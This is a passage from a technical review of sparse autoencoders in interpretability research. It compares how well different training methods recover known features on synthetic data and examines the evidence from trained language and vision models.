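In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested whether training reaches such a dictionary, using L1 autoencoders on 256 features in 64 dimensions. The features formed 128 pairs. Plascencia varied the fraction of nested pairs, in which the second feature occurred only when the first did, from none to all. With no nested pairs, about eight features were active at a time.

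Across 200 long training runs and 3,300 faster ones, no autoencoder recovered all the features or had a column that met the criterion for a merged pair. The reconstructions were almost perfect, but most columns did not match any particular feature. In the longer runs, the median feature's best match had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, and the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing.

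This is a strong reason not to predict the outcome of training from the minimum of the loss. The autoencoders failed equally when no features were nested, so the result isn't evidence that nesting is harmless. The penalties were also weak. The strongest would lower an isolated activation by only 0.01, for features with strengths between 1 and 2. But a stronger penalty might not have helped, since the columns matched the features best at a third of the strongest penalty.

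Even the minimum of the L1-penalised loss is understood only in special cases. Levine (2026) posed the general case as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*: given the angles between features, their sparsity, how they co-occur and the number of samples, when does every minimum recover the true directions, and when does it merge some of them?

### Remedies and their costs

Weakening the L1 penalty reduces the pressure to merge features, but it also reduces the pressure towards sparsity. When a merged and an unmerged solution both reconstruct the input perfectly, the merged one has the lower loss for every positive penalty coefficient λ.

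Till proposed an extra penalty on the cosine similarities between decoder columns. It would discourage the column m, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both f₁ and f₂. In a quick test, one commenter trained an autoencoder with 8,192 units on a one-layer language model. The penalty lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 18 active units instead of 17. Both changes are small, but the test didn't establish whether the units came closer to the true features.

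This penalty can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the right one, because features in superposition overlap. For the three correct vectors at 120°, the absolute cosine similarities add up to 1.5. For two perpendicular columns and a duplicate of one of them, they add up to only 1. The penalty also takes a lot of computation, since 100,000 columns form five billion pairs. Commenters suggested comparing each column only with its nearest neighbours.

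Other designs build in a hierarchy. Matryoshka autoencoders require the first few units to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first few dozen, and so on. If an early "dog" unit stays off for labradors, the early units reconstruct labradors badly, and later units can't make up for it. Plascencia cites experiments on synthetic feature trees in which this reduced absorption. However, keeping the general unit on alongside the specific one gives an L1 penalty of 2 instead of √2, as calculated above, so at the same level of sparsity something else must be reconstructed less well. *Tree SAE* instead learns which units are the parents of which. A hierarchy helps little with features such as "red" and "triangle", where neither implies the other.

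A third approach replaces the single-layer encoder with matching pursuit, which is slower than encoding in a single pass. Plascencia cites work in which this recovered hierarchies that ordinary autoencoders missed. It is unknown whether any of these designs would do better on Plascencia's own data.

Mencattini and colleagues argue that no change of architecture can avoid the trade-off, and that the way to reduce polysemanticity without it is to change the training data so that features occur apart more often. This would help most when units are scarce, because the frequency of each combination then determines whether it gets a unit. When there are spare units, a joint unit is still worthwhile as long as the features sometimes occur together. For labradors and dogs, there are no samples to add, because every labrador is a dog. The autoencoder would also be fitted to a different mix of inputs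 from the one the network normally processes.

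## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so a dictionary learned from one cannot be checked against the truth. Synthetic data make this check possible because the researcher chooses the feature vectors F, draws sparse strengths x and computes y = F x. The autoencoder receives only y, and the researcher then compares its columns with F and its codes with x. This tests the loss, the training and the encoder together, but only on the kind of data the researcher chose to generate.

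### Scores for directions and codes

Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) measures how well an autoencoder has found the directions. For each true feature, take the largest cosine similarity between its vector and any decoder column, then average over the features:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The score is 1 if every feature has a column pointing in exactly the same direction. It doesn't depend on column order or surplus columns, so it works for dictionaries of any size, but it doesn't penalise duplicates.

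The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the codes match the features' true strengths. The calculation starts with the correlation, over many samples, between each hidden unit's activation and each feature's true strength. It then pairs units with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the largest sum of absolute correlations. The MCC is the average absolute correlation across these pairs. An MCC of 1 means that the codes match the true strengths up to order and scale.

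A low MCC can come from wrong columns or from an encoder that activates the wrong units, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues also measure the columns and the choice of units separately. Papers also use the term for different quantities. O'Neill and colleagues compute an MCC for dictionaries as well as for codes, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to mean the average absolute cosine similarity between columns and features paired one to one.

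Both scores can be misleadingly high in few dimensions. In the running example, the dictionary that copies the two neurons has columns pointing right, left, up and down. Its best cosine similarities with the three arrows are 1, 0.866 and 0.866, so its MMCS is 0.91. If the features appear one at a time, its MCC is exactly 1, because the "right" unit fires only for f₁, the "up" unit only for f₂ and the "down" unit only for f₃. The pairing leaves out the "left" unit, which fires for both f₂ and f₃. A high MMCS is less likely to arise by chance in many dimensions. In 256 dimensions, the best of 512 random columns has a cosine similarity of only about 0.19 with a given feature.

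### The experiment of 2022

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran the first well-known test of this kind at Conjecture in 2022. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made about five features active at a time, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some features were active more often than others. They trained L1 autoencoders on the sums of the active features and compared the columns with the true directions, using the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS).

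The simple method worked, which slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought that an autoencoder might well reconstruct the data with the wrong directions. With 512 hidden units, it recovered the features for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. Below that range, the reconstruction loss could be low while recovery was poor, and above it too few units were active. Recovery was almost complete for dictionaries from the true size to about eight times that size, and the recovery score declined slowly for larger dictionaries.

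Their coefficient differs from the λ used in the previous sections because they divided the squared error by the number of dimensions and the L1 norm by the number of hidden units. With 256 dimensions and 512 units, λ is half their coefficient, so the good range is about 0.015 to 0.15. At those values, an isolated activation is too small by 0.008 to 0.075, which is modest for features with an average strength of 0.5. The same division helps to explain why larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients, since with eight times as many units, the same coefficient gives an eighth of the λ.

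The team also looked for signs of good settings that don't require knowing the features. One was dead units, which appeared only when the dictionary or the coefficient was too large. The largest dictionary and coefficient without any dead units were 512 and 0.177, well inside the good range. Another sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since dictionaries that learn the wrong features can be wrong in many ways and are unlikely to match. A reader noticed in the plots that agreement seemed to peak for a dictionary half the true size, which would make sense if small dictionaries learn the most common features and leave out the rest, instead of learning combinations.

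Commenters pointed out several ways these data were easier than a real network's activity. All the features had the same range of strengths. Their directions were random, whereas a network learns its directions and may place related features close together. With only two features per dimension, there was little interference. The frequencies of different features were correlated, but given those frequencies, the features occurred independently. The experiment therefore hardly tested the co-occurrence that leads L1 autoencoders to merge features. The researchers agreed that strong interference was more realistic and could explain why their results on a small language model looked different.

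### Penalising a network's own neurons

In the same year, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* applied an L1 penalty to the neurons of networks trained on a task. The main task randomly projected 512 features, with eight active on average, into 64 dimensions, and a network with one ReLU layer had to output each feature's strength. This task is easier than an autoencoder's because the true strengths are the training target.

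To measure monosemanticity, the researchers presented each feature alone at strength 1 and divided each neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

Without any penalty, networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The loss on the task therefore didn't determine how the neurons divided up the features. An L1 penalty changes that by giving solutions with sparser activity a lower loss. The negative starting biases described earlier lead training towards the monosemantic solutions without changing the loss function. They start near −1, and a slow decay raises them until neurons begin to fire.

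Even the most monosemantic of these networks kept about 65 neurons that responded to most features, one more than the number of input dimensions. These neurons mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Monosemantic neurons also became rarer as the data became less sparse, starting at about 16 active features at a time, and almost none were left at 128, twice the number of dimensions. Cui and colleagues found the same trend in autoencoders, whose units responded to fewer features on average when the features were sparser.

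### Testing the encoder and the dictionary separately

An autoencoder must learn the dictionary and the encoder at once, which makes its failures hard to diagnose. O'Neill and colleagues separated the two tasks. Their basic dataset had 16 features in eight dimensions, with exactly three active in each sample. They compared a standard single-layer encoder to encoders with an extra hidden layer and to methods that optimise the code for each input.

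When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, the extra layer raised the MCC by about 0.1. All the larger encoders overtook the standard one after roughly the same amount of computation, whatever their width. In a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the gap was slightly wider.

With the true dictionary fixed and the encoders trained only to reconstruct, the extra layer again improved results by nearly 10%. The best codes came from starting with the standard encoder's output and optimising the code for each input. Both results are consistent with the amortisation gap theorem.

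When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, as is normally the case, the encoders ended up with similar codes. Sparse coding, which optimises each input's code while learning the dictionary, beat them by more than 10%. Both sparse coding and the larger encoders learned dictionaries about 10% better than the standard autoencoder's. This suggests that a poor encoder does damage during training by causing the decoder to learn the wrong columns.

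The differences held across most combinations of feature count, dimension and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, the methods scored higher if the codes or the dictionary were known. With neither known, they scored lower, at about 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.7 to 0.8, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

These scores need careful interpretation because half of the true strengths, which follow a normal distribution, are negative, and a ReLU unit can't output negative values. A unit that reproduced a feature's positive strengths perfectly and returned zero otherwise would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the feature's true strengths. Sparse coding as O'Neill and colleagues define it allows negative codes, which may account for some of its advantage.

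### Where autoencoders level off

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the most thorough of these comparisons. They used between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions, usually with ten active at a time, at strengths between 0 and 1. They tested four types of autoencoder, each with as many hidden units as features: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, and one that chooses its units by matching pursuit. During training, the first feature appeared only alongside others from the first half of the features. One test set resembled the training data, while the other combined the first feature only with features from the second half.

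Given the true dictionary, an L1 solver reached an MCC of at least 0.95 at every size on inputs like the training data. As the number of dimensions increased, the solver's MCC jumped to nearly 1 around the compressed-sensing threshold, but the autoencoders' MCC levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5, even with more dimensions than recovery required.

More data didn't help the autoencoders much either. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, raising the number of training samples from 100 to 100,000 improved the L1 and TopK types only slightly, and they levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45. JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Classical dictionary learning rose from 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 samples, so the data contained enough information to find the features that the autoencoders missed.

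To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, they kept each autoencoder's learned dictionary and replaced its encoder with the L1 solver. The MCC should have risen sharply if the encoder were the main problem, but it stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting the solver from the encoder's codes made no difference, as expected for a convex problem. Changing the solver's λ raised the MCC a little, at best from about 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 features. Rescaling the dictionary's columns didn't help, because their lengths were already right and their directions were wrong.

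The learned dictionaries were still useful as starting points for classical dictionary learning, which needed 20 to 50 fewer rounds of updates than from a random start. TopK gave the best starting point. With 100 features, its columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and classical dictionary learning raised its MCC from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds.

A more powerful encoder still fails on unfamiliar combinations of features. In the small example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. The encoder then recovered the codes almost perfectly for pairs it had seen in training, but it still encoded the withheld pair as one of the familiar ones.

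The experiment is good evidence that a barely sparse L1 autoencoder learns the wrong dictionary, but weak evidence about a well-tuned one. With 100 features, the encoder activated about 90% of its units for every input, though only ten features were present. About 10% of the active units were correct, the same share as if it had activated every unit. The L1 coefficient in training was 0.0001, a thousandth of the value the researchers gave the L1 solver. They varied the solver's coefficient to check that this mismatch didn't explain their results, but that can't show what dictionary the autoencoder would have learned with a stronger penalty.

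Too little training data may also explain the failures at large sizes. Those experiments used 5,000 training samples, so with 10,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature appeared in only about five samples. Classical dictionary learning also failed at that size, with an MCC of about 0.3. The autoencoders' columns were no better with 5,000 features, and even TopK, which activated the right number of units, chose the right ones only 3% of the time.

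### More features per dimension

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because they had only about two features per dimension. Their own test had 32 per dimension, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of units and average number of active units. None of the four types they trained used an L1 penalty.

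When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active units for a whole batch instead of for each input, had a column with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet these three types explained about 67% of the variance in the activation vectors, which many researchers would take as a sign of a fairly good autoencoder.

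In a second test, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This follows from minimising an average loss, since a feature that rarely appears contributes very little to it.

Features can sometimes be recovered even when they far outnumber the dimensions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* also used 32 features per dimension (4,096 in 128), but only three were active at a time. Its bias adaptation method recovered nearly all the features from 100,000 samples while its units were rarely active.

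A stronger encoder can make results worse. *SynthSAEBench* tested autoencoders with matching pursuit on a large synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features, and found that they reconstructed the data better without learning the true features. They did this by fitting the noise from overlapping directions. The gains that O'Neill and colleagues saw from stronger encoders may therefore not carry over to more realistic data.

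### From matching directions to causal tests

A column that points along a feature is useful only if its unit fires when the feature is present. Bal (2026) tested whether this happens in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, with each feature present 5% of the time and each less important than the one before. The network represented 22 features and dropped the other ten. Because the network learned the feature directions, the test answers one objection to the 2022 experiment.

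Bal then trained L1 and TopK autoencoders with 128 hidden units on the network's activations. A feature counted as recovered if some column had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. The averages over three runs were:

| Autoencoder | Active units | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 77% |
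| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 100% |

In eight dimensions, 128 random columns would match about 11% of the features by this test, so the densest autoencoders did little or no better than chance. Recovery improved steadily as the codes became sparser. An average input contained only about 1.1 of the represented features, so even four active units were too many. An L1 penalty above 0.1 might therefore have recovered more than 77% of the features.

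The L1 autoencoder also showed the expected shrinkage. When Bal kept the autoencoder's choice of active units and optimised only their activations, the activations rose by 22.5% on average and the squared error fell by 91%. In the TopK autoencoder, the average activation didn't change.

Bal ran the causal tests on two of the TopK autoencoders. Bal presented each feature alone, set the activation of its best-matching unit to zero and measured how much the network's output for that feature fell. In the autoencoder with k = 13, 17 of the 22 matched units (77%) never fired for their features, so switching them off had no effect. Bal's abstract gives the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.9 threshold, but according to the body of the paper, only one of those 17 features passed. In the autoencoder with k = 4, all 22 features passed and two of the matched units never fired.

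Bal repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic procedure. The autoencoder with k = 4 again had two inactive matches out of 22, and the one with k = 13 had three out of 18. With k = 13, the earlier runs had recovered only about two or three features, so the counts for that setting are very unstable.

All of the inactive matches in the repeated experiment came from pairs of features with almost exactly opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 had a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and unit 78 was the best match for both. This unit fired whenever feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. The score still counted it as a nearly perfect match for feature 8 because it used absolute values. Setting the unit's activation to a negative value produced feature 8 in the network's output, but the encoder cannot produce negative activations.

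This is a flaw in the score more than in the autoencoder. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's definition of MMCS keeps the sign, so unit 78 would not have counted as a match for feature 8. The audit also tests only the best-matching unit for each feature. Another of the 128 units may well point towards feature 8 and fire for it, and at least one must if the autoencoder reconstructs that feature accurately. Bal's check is still worth making, because a single pass through the encoder shows whether a matched unit ever fires.

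### Why the results of 2022 and 2026 differ

The number of features per dimension can't be the whole explanation, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues' L1 autoencoder failed with 100 features in 47 dimensions, almost the same ratio as in 2022. The experiments differ more in how many features were active relative to the number of dimensions. The table compares the number of dimensions in five experiments with the number an L1 solver would need if it knew the true dictionary. The estimate is 2k ln(n/k), where the factor of 2 comes from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' small experiments.

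| Experiment | Features | Active | Dimensions needed | Dimensions available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 | 5 | 46 | 256 | L1 found almost all directions |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 4,096 | 3 | 43 | 128 | Bias adaptation found nearly all |
| Bal | 22 | 1.1 | 7 | 8 | L1 found up to 77% |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 46 | 47 | L1 codes had an MCC of about 0.4 |
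| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 203 | 100 | TopK found 99.9%, three others almost none |

The 2022 experiment had more than five times as many dimensions as an L1 solver needs. The extra dimensions reduce interference, which a single-layer encoder can't correct for. If the encoder's weights equal the true feature vectors, the interference in each unit has a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the 2022 data and about 0.27 in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' data, while the average feature strength is 0.5 in both. The encoder can therefore pick out most active features in the first dataset but will make many mistakes in the second. Those mistakes also damage the decoder's columns during training, and replacing the encoder afterwards doesn't repair them.

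The TopK result of Korznikov and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern. Their data had only half the dimensions that the estimate requires, so even an L1 solver with the true dictionary would probably get many codes wrong, but TopK still found the directions. Evidently an autoencoder can learn the dictionary even when it's not possible to recover each code, because errors in individual codes may average out over many samples.

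The other likely cause is that the penalty was too weak. In 2022, the team at Conjecture tried many coefficients and found a range that worked. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained their L1 autoencoder with one very small coefficient, and its dense codes resemble those Conjecture got below that range. Bal's results also suggest this cause, since recovery rose from near chance to 77% as the coefficient λ increased from 0.003 to 0.1. Plascencia's unsuccessful L1 autoencoders also had weak penalties, but strengthening the penalties didn't help, so tuning may not be enough.

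The choice of score explains little of the difference between the two experiments' results. The 2022 experiment measured directions. The later one, by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, mainly measured codes, but it also measured directions, and those were poor for every type of autoencoder except TopK. The unfamiliar combinations in the later experiment's test data don't explain its low scores either, because scores levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5 even on combinations like those in training.

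Two simple experiments would help to separate the effects of interference and penalty strength. One is to train L1 autoencoders on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' 100 features with a wide range of penalty coefficients. The other is to repeat the 2022 experiment with the best coefficient while gradually reducing the number of dimensions from 256 to about 46.

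## Evidence from trained language and vision models

The recovery scores of the previous section require known features, so for trained networks researchers rely on four indirect signs instead:

- People or language models can describe what activates a hidden unit.
- Separate training runs find the same units.
- The codes help to predict known concepts.
- Changing a unit's activation changes the network's output in the way its description suggests.

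Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warned that such signs may not occur together. A unit can be easy to describe even if the network never uses it, and a code can be useful for a task without giving each feature its own unit.

### An early attempt on a language model

The researchers who recovered 512 synthetic features in 2022 also tried their L1 autoencoder on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. They mostly didn't find the signs that had marked good settings on synthetic data. No units died even in a dictionary of 102,400, and the best dictionary size wasn't clear from the loss. Dictionaries of different sizes had a mean maximum cosine similarity of at most about 0.4. Random directions in a layer of 1,024 neurons would score about 0.14, so the dictionaries overlapped somewhat,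 but most of their columns didn't match. The researchers suspected that they had too little training data and that even the largest dictionary might have been too small.

### Describing what activates a unit

Bricken and colleagues turned to L1 autoencoders after failing to build a language model with monosemantic neurons. Sparse activity inside a network doesn't prevent polysemanticity, as their four-feature calculation illustrates, so they left the network unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

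The main dictionary used 4,096 units to describe a layer of 512 neurons. One researcher scored a sample of 162 units and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 for the autoencoder's units and 0 for the neurons. Those scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The language model Claude also wrote descriptions of the units and neurons, then used them to guess which words each would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

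One hidden unit responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens that activated the unit. The neuron most correlated with this unit responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the unit's decoder column had entries of magnitude at least 0.1 for 27 neurons. This is an example of the alignment claim in a real network, since a feature spread over many neurons had a single hidden unit that mostly responded to it.

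However, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script when the unit was barely active, compared with 98% at activations above 5. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such weak activations could mean that a column lies at a slight angle to the true feature. The unit also stayed off for some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where another Arabic unit fired. That looks like absorption, but the network might represent the prefix as a separate feature.

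Huben and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each unit they rated in Pythia-70M. A language model then predicted the unit's activations from that description, and the unit's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They compared 150 units from an L1 autoencoder with the same number of neurons, random directions, and directions from two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The first finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and the second finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.

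The L1 units had the highest average scores in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. The absolute scores were modest. The first five units of the layer-1 dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and a unit described as responding to legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. Huben and colleagues point out that the rating method may work less well in later layers, where features can be more complex and are often easier to explain by their effect on the output.

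A good description may also reflect the text more than the network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of their model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the autoencoder's units responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a later comparison in which trained networks and networks with random weights received similar automated ratings in several settings. High automated ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a network learned.

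### Changing a unit's activation

Interventions give better evidence that the network uses a direction, because the autoencoder's training doesn't involve the later layers. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic unit's contribution from the activation vector, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. When they held units at high activations, the model produced text that fitted the units' descriptions.

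They also replaced the whole activation vector with its reconstruction. This kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides, or 94.5% with a dictionary of 131,072 units. These percentages measure how much useful information the reconstruction preserves, but a dictionary that copied every neuron would score 100% without separating any features.

Huben and colleagues tested the L1 penalty more directly. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then replaced Bob with another name, ran the model again, and copied the activations of selected hidden units from the second run into the first. The fewer units they had to copy to make the first run's predictions resemble the second's, the more precisely the dictionary had located the relevant information.

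The L1 dictionary needed fewer changes than principal component analysis. A dictionary trained with λ = 0 had no such advantage, so the benefit came from the penalty, not the autoencoder's architecture. However, a stronger penalty made the reconstruction worse, so the two sets of predictions stayed further apart even after Huben and colleagues had copied many units.

A successful intervention can still be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others, which can be illustrated with two neurons. Suppose the first neuron is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second neuron is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The activation vector is (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it.

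The two activation vectors differ by 1/√2 along the direction (1, 1)/√2, so copying this component from the first input to the second adds (½, ½) to the second input's activations. This raises the second neuron to ½ and changes the output through a route the network never normally uses. The direction therefore responds to the concept and controls the output, but it isn't how the network uses the concept.

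The opposite error is also possible. If a network carries the same information along two routes, removing a unit from one of them may change nothing, even though the network uses that unit.

### Agreement between training runs

If the data determine the dictionary, different random starting weights should lead to the same columns. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* tested this on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B by training autoencoders with 66,000 units on computer code. It used three methods, L1, TopK and the grouped version of bias adaptation, and trained three autoencoders with each, starting from different random weights. All of them had JumpReLU units, so the L1 version differed slightly from the autoencoder in the earlier sections.

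A unit counted as consistent if both other runs had a unit pointing in a similar direction. The researchers varied the required cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.9. They ranked units by how strongly or how selectively they activated, and considered only the top 0.3% (about 200 units) or the top 0.05% (about 33). L1 was more consistent than TopK in all four comparisons, and than bias adaptation in three. Bias adaptation was ahead only among the 33 or so units with the largest activations.

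L1 did this even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the other two methods at the same level of sparsity. This is further evidence that a lower reconstruction loss doesn't mean a better-determined dictionary. But the comparison covers at most 0.3% of the units, so it is weak evidence about the typical unit.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, measured agreement between training runs across a whole dictionary of 16,384 units. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M without an L1 penalty, and added a small L2 penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same partner in another run. Across three seeds, adding the L2 penalty raised the proportion of live features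 that were shared from under 2% to about 35%.

The percentage rose much more than the number of reproducible features, mainly because the weight penalty left fewer units alive. With 40 active units per input, only 1,699 of the 16,384 units remained alive. If 35% of those were shared, that is about 600 units, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 units would learn similar features, but they didn't test one.

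They also tested steering, which means adding a unit's column to the activation vector to push the model's writing towards the concept in the unit's description. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the regularised autoencoder, but this excludes 115 of its 300 sampled units, which had no valid description. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 8%. Average interpretability ratings hardly changed.

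The only L1 version of this experiment used raw images of handwritten digits. In it, an L2 weight penalty raised the share of live features found in all three runs from about 2% to 22.5%.

Checking whether separate training runs agree helps to catch accidents of training, such as a unit that represents two features because of its starting weights. It can't detect errors that lower the loss. If merging "labrador" with "dog" reduces the L1 penalty, every run can learn the same merged column. Runs can also disagree without either being wrong, because a network may have more features than the autoencoder has units, and each run may then find a different subset of them.

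### Predicting known concepts

Another approach is to choose a concept that people have already labelled and test whether the codes predict it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this with eight text-classification datasets, covering topics such as people's occupations, the sentiment of product reviews and programming languages. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the raw activations, on an autoencoder's codes, and on codes from classical dictionary learning. The average accuracies were:

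| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Autoencoder codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Dictionary learning codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The Gemma autoencoder was a TopK model. The dictionary learning method used the L1 penalty, solving a separate problem for each input with a dictionary of 16,384 columns. It beat the autoencoder on all eight Gemma datasets and made about a fifth fewer errors on average. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had found the same ranking on small synthetic problems. The Gemma result also shows that solving for each code separately is practical with a dictionary of this size.

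However, its advantage over raw activations is less than 0.2 percentage points on both models. Autoencoder codes beat raw activations on one Gemma dataset of news articles, although the paper states that they never do. The difference was 0.07 points, well within the margin of error.

These accuracies measure usefulness much more than separation, because a probe can combine any number of units. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45°, both neurons are polysemantic, but adding their activations and dividing by √2 gives x₁ exactly, so a probe on those neurons would be perfect. Neither high accuracy on the codes nor equal accuracy on codes and raw activations therefore shows whether the autoencoder separated the features.

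The datasets also don't test unfamiliar combinations of concepts, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect the clearest differences. They say that no public benchmark for natural text withholds known combinations from the training data.

### Measures of polysemanticity

Polysemanticity can't be measured directly in a language model, so researchers use substitutes such as automated ratings and probing accuracy. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* proposes a way to check these substitutes. According to its theory, an autoencoder that has fewer active units and reconstructs more accurately than another should be more polysemantic. The test takes every pair in which one autoencoder is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one, and calculates how often a measure ranks the worse autoencoder as more polysemantic. This rate would be zero for a perfect measure and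 one half for a random one.

The paper applied this test to nine common measures, using existing autoencoders for Gemma. On TopK autoencoders, automated interpretability ratings did worst, putting 89% of pairs in the wrong order. Probing with a few units did best, with 35% wrong, followed by a measure of feature splitting, with 44%. A measure of absorption was close to chance. The paper also tested ReLU autoencoders, which probably used an L1 penalty, since ReLU alone doesn't keep codes very sparse. On these, every measure except the one for splitting tended to put pairs in the wrong order.

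No measure clearly passed, but the test may be too strict. The theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity that any autoencoder could achieve within given limits on activity and error, and real autoencoders can be far from that minimum. For example, a barely trained autoencoder may have more active units, larger errors and more polysemantic columns than a well-trained one, and a measure that ranked the two correctly would fail the test. The results are a good reason to distrust automated ratings as a measure of polysemanticity, but they don't establish that the ratings are wrong 89% of the time.

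### Concepts that extend across an image

People have labelled many images in detail, so researchers studying vision models can check where in an image a unit should be active. A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches and produces an activation vector for each. An ordinary autoencoder encodes each patch separately, and its loss stays the same if the patches are shuffled. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* interprets this as an assumption that neighbouring patches contain independent concepts. This is separate from whether different features occur independently.

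Neighbouring patches in real images are not independent, because grass or a staircase usually covers many of them. In activations from the vision model DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted it better than other patches from the same image did. The paper argues that ignoring this dependence fragments concepts, so that units fail to fire on parts of an object and different units explain neighbouring patches of the same region.

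Its alternative splits each code into a smooth part, which the encoder estimates from the surrounding patches, and a local part for what remains. The loss penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches. The general form of the loss also includes an L1 penalty on each part, but the researchers tested the idea with TopK, BatchTopK, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders.

For each labelled class of object or surface, they found the single unit that detected it best and compared it with a linear probe trained on the labels. With TopK, the best units reached 57.5% of the probe's F1 score (which penalises both missed and false detections) in the ordinary autoencoder and 65.4% in the new version. The new version's codes also followed the boundaries of labelled regions more closely, and a language model rated its units as more monosemantic. All four types improved on these measures.

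This is a more direct test of separation than the text-classification results because it tests whether one unit matches one concept. The best single units still performed much worse than the probe. Part of the gain may also come from the new encoder's access to neighbouring patches, which an ordinary encoder lacks. On synthetic images, however, the spatial penalty improved recovery compared with the same encoder without the penalty, so the extra information is probably not the whole explanation.

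The new autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately, mostly in fine detail. The ordinary ones explained 0.11 more of the variance in patterns that change slowly across the image, and 0.37 more in patterns that change quickly from patch to patch. This loss matters if DINOv2 uses the fine detail, which can't be determined from labels for whole objects and surfaces.
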